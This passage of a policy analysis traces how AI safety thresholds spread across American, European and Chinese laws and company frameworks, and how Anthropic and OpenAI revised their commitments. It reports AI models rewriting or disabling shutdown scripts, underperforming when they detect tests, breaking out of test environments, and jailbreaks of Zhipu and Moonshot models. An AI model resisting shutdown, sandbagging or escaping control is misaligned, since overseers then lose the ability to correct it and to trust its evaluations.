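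Copying California's law made New York's stricter in a few places. The casualty threshold fell by half. The June version also protected a developer when another person inflicted the harm, unless the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" and the harm was a foreseeable result. The final version requires only that the model could "materially contribute" to the harm.

Whether the copying lowered the standard overall depends on what Hochul would have done otherwise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her memo, where she wrote that she was signing the bill "on the basis of this agreement" about the changes. If she would otherwise have vetoed the June version, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York gained a law it would not have had, but if she would eventually have signed something stronger, California's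 example weakened the result. Her negotiating position suggests that a veto was a real possibility, but nobody outside her office can know.

Industry pressed New York to copy California's law. Julie Samuels, president of the industry group Tech:NYC, told WRVO (2025) that if New York did so, "there would be a de facto national standard". After Hochul signed New York's bill, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step towards clearer expectations for companies that operate in several states. Vogel's California effect also relies on companies wanting the same rules everywhere, but he argues that this leads them to support stricter laws at home. In New York, it helped to replace a stricter bill with a weaker one.

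### From company policy to law

Company practice also became law. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature describes safety frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had "already voluntarily established", but adds that not all of them report consistently enough. The final version of New York's law repeats the finding almost word for word. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

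In July 2025, a committee amended the bill to require developers to describe their capability thresholds. The committee also wanted developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and, from 2030, to undergo yearly independent audits. In September the legislature dropped the audits. Large developers must now publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but each still chooses its own thresholds and tests.

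California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The developer can avoid the fine by changing the framework first, for example by loosening a threshold, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code does not set the capability level of each tier, so two companies could comply with very different thresholds.

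According to the San Francisco Public Press, Anthropic was the only major developer to support SB 53 publicly, and it spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. This fits the California effect better than events in New York do, because Anthropic already published a framework and the law requires its large competitors to publish one too. But the law does not require any of the particular thresholds in Anthropic's framework.

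### One document for California and Europe

OpenAI responded to these laws in 2026 by publishing a single document for both jurisdictions, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as meeting "baseline legal requirements". It keeps its Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where that approach goes beyond the law.

The new document's capability levels came from OpenAI. Its biological and cyber tiers closely follow the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. OpenAI also credits METR with introducing the idea of responsible scaling policies and acknowledges drawing on it. The publication dates alone left this history unclear, but OpenAI's acknowledgment supports METR's part in it.

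The risks and definitions come more from the law. The new document covers the four risks that the EU's Code requires signatories to assess: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has no threshold for manipulation. The new document adopts the EU's name for that risk but does not really supply a usable threshold either. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release would address the risk better than testing beforehand.

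OpenAI has adapted California's definition in a document it uses in Europe. It gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as examples of systemic risk, the EU's term, and repeats California's list of crimes when it describes loss of control. But it leaves out serious injuries, which California counts along with deaths. The omission cannot narrow OpenAI's legal duties, but anyone who copied the figure from OpenAI would get a weaker version of California's threshold.

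OpenAI performs some duties only for the EU. Its Irish subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, and the company updates reports only for models subject to the EU AI Act when new evidence undermines the case that their risks are acceptable. It uses the same assessment across jurisdictions, as one would expect if test results are useful everywhere and procedures are easy to confine to one market.

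Anthropic has kept its compliance framework for California separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Mowshowitz noted. California's SB 53 covers cyberattacks, so the compliance framework has to address them, even though the Responsible Scaling Policy no longer has a threshold for them. A company that treats its legal document as a formality may still have to cover more in it than in its voluntary policy.

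Both documents mostly do only what the law requires. The two companies had thresholds before either law existed, and neither law required them to make those thresholds stricter. The best evidence of de facto spread is that OpenAI uses the EU's list of risks for models it also sells in the United States, where no law requires companies to assess manipulation. Even this is weak evidence, because OpenAI releases largely the same models in both markets and has to assess them for Europe anyway. A model released only in the United States would be a better test.

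### Federal pre-emption and European enforcement

Federal law could override the American state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to limit state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Such an order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws, but only Congress or the courts can set those laws aside. Hochul still signed the first version of the RAISE Act days later and the final one on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's law has applied since January 2026.

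California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purpose. A new federal threshold could therefore spread to California even if Congress left state laws in place, though the state legislature would still have to adopt it.

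The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that could mean $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The EU has the stricter threshold and the larger penalty, but other governments have not copied either one.

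### Frontier models below the threshold

The threshold that did spread, 10^26 operations, may already be too high. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

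More efficient training makes a fixed number weaker each year. Suppose that a dangerous ability took 10^26 operations to reach in 2023, and that the amount needed has halved every year since. By 2026 the same ability would take:

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

The EU's threshold would still catch such a model, but California's would not. If the amount fell to a third each year, the result would be about 3.7 × 10^24, below both thresholds. These rates are only illustrations, but they show how a lower threshold delays the problem without solving it.

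California's main duties do not apply to a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. Its developer does not have to cover the model in its framework or publish a transparency report, and the state only encourages the developer to report safety incidents. New York dropped that encouragement. Companies can still apply their own policies to these models, and OpenAI states that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Voluntary policies may therefore cover more than American law does for these models.

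SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to foundation models of any size, as long as the company has trained, or started training, at least one model above the threshold. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, and it no longer includes a clause from the June version that covered models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model to train a smaller one. That clause would have applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, even if it took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

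California's legislators expected the 10^26 threshold to become outdated. The committee warned in its September analysis that more efficient training could reduce the computation needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general update which developers the law covers, but the legislature removed that power. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definition by 1 January 2027, and it may propose criteria based on capabilities. If California then changes its definition, New York and South Korea will keep 10^26 until they amend their own rules.

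## Whether Chinese developers and authorities adopt the same thresholds

A threshold that only American and European developers use is not an international standard. China is the hardest test, because its leading developers compete with American ones and its government has its own way of regulating AI. Chinese researchers have written a framework that resembles Western ones and openly draws on them, and two leading developers began to build on it in 2026. The Chinese government shares many of the concerns behind these frameworks, but it does not yet impose duties based on a model's capabilities.

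### Red lines and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says they meant it as an example for developers to adopt. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching one. The two lines separate green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green-zone models routinely, with continued monitoring. In the yellow zone they must strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and in the red zone they must suspend development, deployment or both until they reduce the risk.

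One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The American companies' lower biological thresholds address the same danger, but this wording does not specify whose barriers count or how far they must fall. The framework does name two benchmarks for testing it, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

A red line describes an outcome, so it is closer to a risk threshold than to a capability threshold. Yellow lines describe threat scenarios, which combine the setting where people use the model, the person or fault that could cause harm, and what the model makes possible. Only the last is a capability, so the same model could be in different zones in different settings.

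The yellow line builds on Western frameworks. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which set out the principle behind the laboratory's tests, presents the line as a way to "complement and extend" frameworks such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. This acknowledgement concerns the trigger itself, unlike OpenAI's acknowledgements of its rivals.

A second version followed in July 2026. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), this version has red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

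### Testing 18 models

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the first version of the framework to 18 models and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Eight of the models came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the other ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral.

| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
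| AI research outside human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical | The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in the yellow zone |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in the yellow zone |
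| Collusion between models | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The biological result left uncertainty similar to that which led Anthropic and OpenAI to switch on safeguards that year. The Shanghai researchers did not control the models they tested, so their finding had no automatic consequences.

The laboratory also cited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR on frontier risks, and ran some of its tests on Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its work was close to a common test in that it gave Chinese and American models the same tasks, but no developer had agreed to accept its findings.

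The reassuring result on cyber attacks is now out of date. By August 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, was delaying the release of a model's weights because of the model's cyber attack capabilities.

### What Chinese developers have published

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish a framework. METR's index listed all three as not having published one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025) named a framework for each of the five American developers it compared, but none for Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

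In November 2026 Zhipu and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which adopts the red and yellow lines of the Shanghai framework and adapts them to models that anyone can download. Three of its eight contributors work at Zhipu. But the framework makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Zhipu to following them, so it probably does not fulfil the promise Zhipu made in Seoul. It is unclear whether MiniMax or 01.AI has published anything comparable.

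DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but its policy is closer to what the signatories promised. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of how it manages "systemic risk", according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the four risks the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek refers to the red lines of the second Shanghai framework and places each unreleased model in one of three tiers.

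The tier depends on how the model compares with the best downloadable and closed models then available. DeepSeek makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model that is mediocre overall can still reach a high tier for one dangerous ability, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. If a model is at or beyond the frontier in a risk area, DeepSeek may withhold the weights unless it has documented, in an internal analysis, a margin of safety below the red line. The company acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and a still-developing international discussion, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

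There is less evidence for other large developers. Alibaba has published general principles, including reliability and human oversight, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. That review could lead to a threshold but is not one itself.

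Chinese companies also have joint voluntary commitments. One clause calls for a more thorough assessment of how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields", which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reads as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The clause describes the risk only loosely and sets no trigger, pass mark or consequence.

Leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results by the day of launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.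 Companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Many of the 857 models were presumably too weak to need such tests, so the finding about frontier models is more informative than the 3.6%.

### Why downloadable models need a different threshold

Most leading American models run on servers that the developer controls. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights instead, which changes what a threshold can achieve even if the wording is identical.

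The second Shanghai framework relies on three kinds of safeguard in the yellow zone: checks on who the users are, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy it. A developer loses all three once it publishes the weights. Refusal training remains, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid it. The developer also cannot recall the model or make anyone install a corrected version. A developer can therefore restrict access only before it publishes the weights.

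*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that, in Concordia AI's tests, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. If a developer had set its limit at 25%, the hosted version would pass and the downloadable version would fail, although their weights are identical.

Tse and colleagues conclude that a downloadable model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They also argue that tests of a downloadable model should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it by retraining it, not how it behaves as released. DeepSeek has adopted part of this by planning to switch off the protections of its online service when it tests models it is considering releasing for download.

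The consequences of crossing a threshold also have to come earlier. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it and nobody can reactivate it, though users can still supply it themselves. The developer can also release the model in stages or keep it on its own servers. DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, a safeguard that is at least included in the weights.

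Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows that a staged release may achieve little. Zhipu announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because, it said, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Vetted security partners examined it first, and Zhipu published the weights on 28 August. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in most of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, though they also note that the model can help defenders. Still, their result is what one would expect from Tse and colleagues' own account of refusal training.

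Zhipu also tried to keep some control through the licence. Companies that sell access to the model and have revenue above a certain level need a safety review from Zhipu, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. This requirement may restrain a large hosting company, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using a private copy.

Both DeepSeek and Tse and colleagues measure a model partly against what is already available. A downloadable model that only repeats what others offer adds little risk, so Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. This approach has the same weakness as Meta's baseline. Suppose a Chinese model matches the best American one today and needs strict testing. If American developers then move far ahead, a later Chinese model with the same dangerous ability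 would count as well below the frontier and face lighter testing. The fixed red lines limit this drift if developers apply them to every model. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk add up over successive releases.

### The government's framework and standards

China's main official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. It comes from TC260, a committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, that writes many of China's technical standards for AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The committee has published three versions, in 2024, 2025 and September 2026.

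Many of the dangers listed in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) would be familiar to an American developer. They include models that deceive their testers or hide their real abilities, and AI that lets people with little skill carry out complex cyberattacks. TC260 also notes that users can remove the safeguards of open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. Others, such as foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips, have no counterpart in company frameworks.

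TC260 grades an AI system's risk by its level of intelligence and the setting and scale of its use. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, counts five grades and argues that China regulates what AI does, whereas American debate centres on how powerful a model is. SemiAnalysis similarly concluded that TC260's framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to capability, and that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

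Translation makes the texts harder to compare closely. The phrase for "level of intelligence", *zhinenghua shuiping*, can suggest how automated a system is as well as how capable. *Anquan*, in the framework's title, means both safety and security. TC260 prints an English version alongside the Chinese, but a matching English phrase is weak evidence that Chinese and Western authors mean the same thing.

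China is preparing firmer rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A policy from May 2026 requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. These rules apply to a type of product rather than to any system that reaches a set level of dangerous capability. The authorities have also started to build a safety benchmark, which could eventually supply a test for a capability threshold, although the concerns behind it include data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

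| Text | Risk | Trigger | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai framework (2025) | Seven areas tested | Yellow and red lines | Named benchmarks | Stronger safeguards, then suspension |
| Zhipu and Concordia AI (2026) | Adopts the Shanghai framework's lines | Lower for downloadable models | Worst case after tampering | Staged release, then suspension |
| DeepSeek (2026) | Four areas | Tiers relative to the best models, plus red lines | Service protections switched off | Weights may stay private |
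| Industry commitments | Misuse in "frontier fields" | None | General call for assessment | None |
| Official framework 3.0 (2026) | Very broad list | Grades based on use, intelligence and scale | State benchmark under development | No mandatory duty tied to capability |

### Learning, parallel invention or adoption in name only

Learning from shared research best explains the Shanghai framework. People involved in or close to the work credited Anthropic's policy, and the laboratory used British testing software. Personal contact continued over the 2026 framework for downloadable models. Concordia AI held workshops on the subject in Paris and Shanghai, the Shanghai one with the research organisation FAR.AI. Tse and colleagues also thank the American researcher Stephen Casper for comments. Concordia AI now has a role in China similar to METR's in the United States, since it co-wrote the frameworks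 that Zhipu and DeepSeek use and also tests models.

DeepSeek may also have had a European source. Its four risks are nearly the same as those in the EU's Code of Practice, though they also resemble the red lines of the second Shanghai framework. DeepSeek's terminology is stronger evidence, because it calls all four "systemic risks", as the EU does, whereas the Shanghai framework treats systemic risks as a separate category from misuse and loss of control. If DeepSeek took the term from European law, that would be modest evidence of the Brussels effect in a country where few expected American companies' policies to have influence.

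The government seems more likely to have developed its approach independently, since its broad list of dangers and its focus on applications do not look like a copy of any company's framework. Even so, Chinese officials are reacting to some of the same events. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The last resembles an incident Colville describes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face.

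Adoption in name only is hardest to rule out for the developers, because they publish few tests and DeepSeek alone decides whether its margin of safety is large enough. The state can also limit what outsiders learn. Colville reports that Zhipu removed a public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found and now plans to publish such findings through state databases. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not disclose them publicly, so regulators may know much more about these models than foreign researchers do.

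However, some developers have already made small sacrifices. Zhipu delayed releasing its weights for two weeks, and Alibaba and Tencent gave up some of their models' abilities. A company that wanted only the appearance of a framework would not have needed to do this. DeepSeek's policy will face a clearer test when one of its models matches the frontier in a dangerous field and the company has to decide whether to publish the weights.

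## What happens to thresholds when competitors move

The leading American developers have repeatedly revised their frameworks while competing with one another, and comparing the dated versions shows which promises lasted. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all written that the effect of their safeguards depends partly on what other developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made some of their commitments conditional on their rivals' behaviour.

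### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. In the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions. OpenAI would have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed
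- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective"

The announcement doesn't specify what the safeguards must be more protective than. It probably means the rival's safeguards, which would let OpenAI weaken its own substantially. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's block 50. OpenAI could lower its rate to 60 and still be more protective than the rival, but its filters would then let through 40 dangerous requests instead of 5.

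The condition about overall risk should rule out many such cases, but like Meta's baseline, it is easiest to meet when the rival has been most careless. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework relies on this kind of comparison, which it calls "marginal risk". If several companies had the same exception, one careless release could give all of them a reason to loosen their thresholds.

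OpenAI's only stated reason for the exception was the need to respond to a changing frontier. One argument for it is that a filter that only sends attackers to a rival's model inconveniences legitimate users and protects few people. The argument is much weaker if the rival's model is less capable or harder to obtain, which is presumably why OpenAI promised to confirm that the frontier had changed before using the exception. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, on the advice of an internal safety group.

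The same revision tightened some parts of the framework and loosened others. OpenAI added reports on how well its safeguards work. It also moved persuasion out of the framework and left that risk to its rules on model behaviour and political campaigning.

Google DeepMind takes a less explicit position. Its 2025 framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, states that its measures will reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This describes what the measures can achieve and doesn't permit Google DeepMind to do less, but a company that wanted to do less could use it as an argument.

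### Anthropic's revisions from 2023 to 2026

According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next safety level. That commitment lasted until February 2026, but other parts of the policy changed sooner. The table lists the main changes, mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

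| Version | Stricter or broader | Looser or narrower |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI development; new reports on capabilities and safeguards | Up to six months between full evaluations instead of three; threshold for autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint; tests no longer fixed in advance |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
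| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Weight security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; public roadmap of safety goals | No unilateral commitment to pause; cyber category dropped |
| 3.1, April 2026 | States that Anthropic may pause in any circumstances | None |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None |
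| 3.3, May 2026 | None | Threshold for novel weapons rewritten after many models met its literal wording |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Adding up the columns would not show whether the policy became stronger overall, because each change would count once, even though ending the pause commitment matters far more than changing who reads internal reports.

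Anthropic gave mostly technical reasons for the changes it made before 2026. It said testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequency over quality, and admitted that its most recent tests had finished three days late. It relaxed the protection against insiders because it thought attackers were more likely to get unguarded access through a widely usable jailbreak than through stolen weights.

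One of these changes came shortly before the original promise would have become burdensome. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to prepare the next level's tests, and in May it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning an early promise without clearly announcing it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the new one defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. The new policy no longer included the detailed "warning sign evaluations" promised in the original.

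Anthropic said it made the change because capability thresholds do not naturally fall into levels. That may be right. A company is most likely to discover that a promise is unworkable when it has to carry it out, but that is also when a company looking for a way out would change it.

### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic cited competition as its main reason for the February 2026 rewrite. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the less careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*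 identifies the executive as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

Anthropic's old policy was never unconditional. The company could always revise it, and earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. OpenAI's 2025 exception was therefore not the first of its kind. In 2026, Anthropic made its own condition, previously a minor part of the policy, central to it.

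Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) included an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the July version, the first two commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, while it has a significant lead |
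| All those with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their protections, with delays as needed |
| One has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix does not cover the case of a close competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix leaves out, but it does not commit to doing so. This is the case in which a commitment would require the most sacrifice, and in which Anthropic thinks a pause might do harm.

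Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors resembles the middle range of the two-company game, where each company does best by doing what its rival does. The commitment is harder to trigger when there are more competitors, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them. If there are four relevant competitors and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all four is 0.8^4, or about 41%.

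OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix also have different defaults under uncertainty. OpenAI keeps its normal requirements unless it can confirm that a rival has changed the risk, while Anthropic takes on the extra duty only with strong evidence that its competitors are careful or that none is close. OpenAI's text is therefore stricter when nobody knows how well a rival protects its models, which is probably the usual situation.

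Anthropic added a check on using rivals as an excuse. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it defends going ahead partly because rivals' systems pose similar risks, it must explain the comparison in a risk report. Its board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report when this argument is a major part of its defense.

Mowshowitz objected in the post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had gone back on its earlier commitments. In a second post, he called the new text a plan of action that Anthropic could change at any time, so outsiders had to rely on trust. He also cited the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic did not follow the rules it recommends for the whole industry, at least while it was ahead, that would be a sign that its experiment in voluntary self-governance had largely failed.

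Tech Trenches accepts Anthropic's reasoning about competition and finds a well-reasoned change more worrying than one made in bad faith. If a company that cared about safety could remove its strongest promise for sound reasons, other voluntary promises are unlikely to last under the same pressure. I find this the most convincing criticism because it doesn't depend on knowing what Anthropic's executives were thinking.

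### A high cyber score without a threshold

A company's policy text may reveal little about its precautions, as the April 2026 releases showed. GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack but had no cyber threshold to meet. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic continued to test for cyber abilities without a policy commitment to act on the results.

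Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, which is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the more capable model. If the two were equally capable, eight successes in twenty attempts would still split at least this unevenly about 17% of the time. The policies differ regardless of which model was more capable, because a model with GPT-5.5's score would also have crossed no cyber threshold at Anthropic.

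Anthropic nevertheless held Mythos back for a time. When the critic Nathan Calvin included the abandoned pause in his complaints about the company, Amodei responded by listing decisions such as delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering biology requests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost.

Anthropic could end the delay whenever it chose, because no cyber threshold set conditions for ending it. The delay may also have removed a reason for OpenAI to loosen its own requirements, since OpenAI's exception allows this only when a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

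### Whether Anthropic crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and METR disagreed about how close the company was to its threshold for automated AI research. One way to reach it is "dramatic acceleration", Anthropic's term for progress at double the usual pace. In its policy's example, a normal year multiplies the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms by 9, so a year at double the pace would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

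The choice of baseline matters as much as the doubling. Anthropic compares the current pace with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose the expected rate on a capability index is 10 points a year and the fastest is 13. A rise of 22 points in a year would be more than double the first rate but short of the 26 needed to double the second.

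Anthropic had struggled with this judgement all year. In February, it wrote that it was becoming harder and more subjective to confidently rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and how the questions were worded.

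The public version of the August risk report said that AI was speeding up research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible.

METR published two assessments on 5 November, covering different dates. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR used the private report's figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the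 threshold by 15 July.

The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes two, so the index alone is not enough to establish whether the pace had doubled. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but warned that it might have missed one.

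According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

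Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. In its filing with the US securities regulator, which Zinner quotes, the company based the decision on expectations for future models and the overall rate of progress. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed.

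The order of events doesn't show how far METR's findings, rather than Anthropic's own analysis, influenced the decision. Anthropic had warned on 2 November, three days before METR published, that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. It had also seen METR's report before publication in order to redact it.

Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, which could look like moving the threshold as its models approached it. The April revision made clear that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold. This mattered because staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the measured increase in the pace of progress. The July revision excluded AI help that merely offsets other slowdowns, but Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November.

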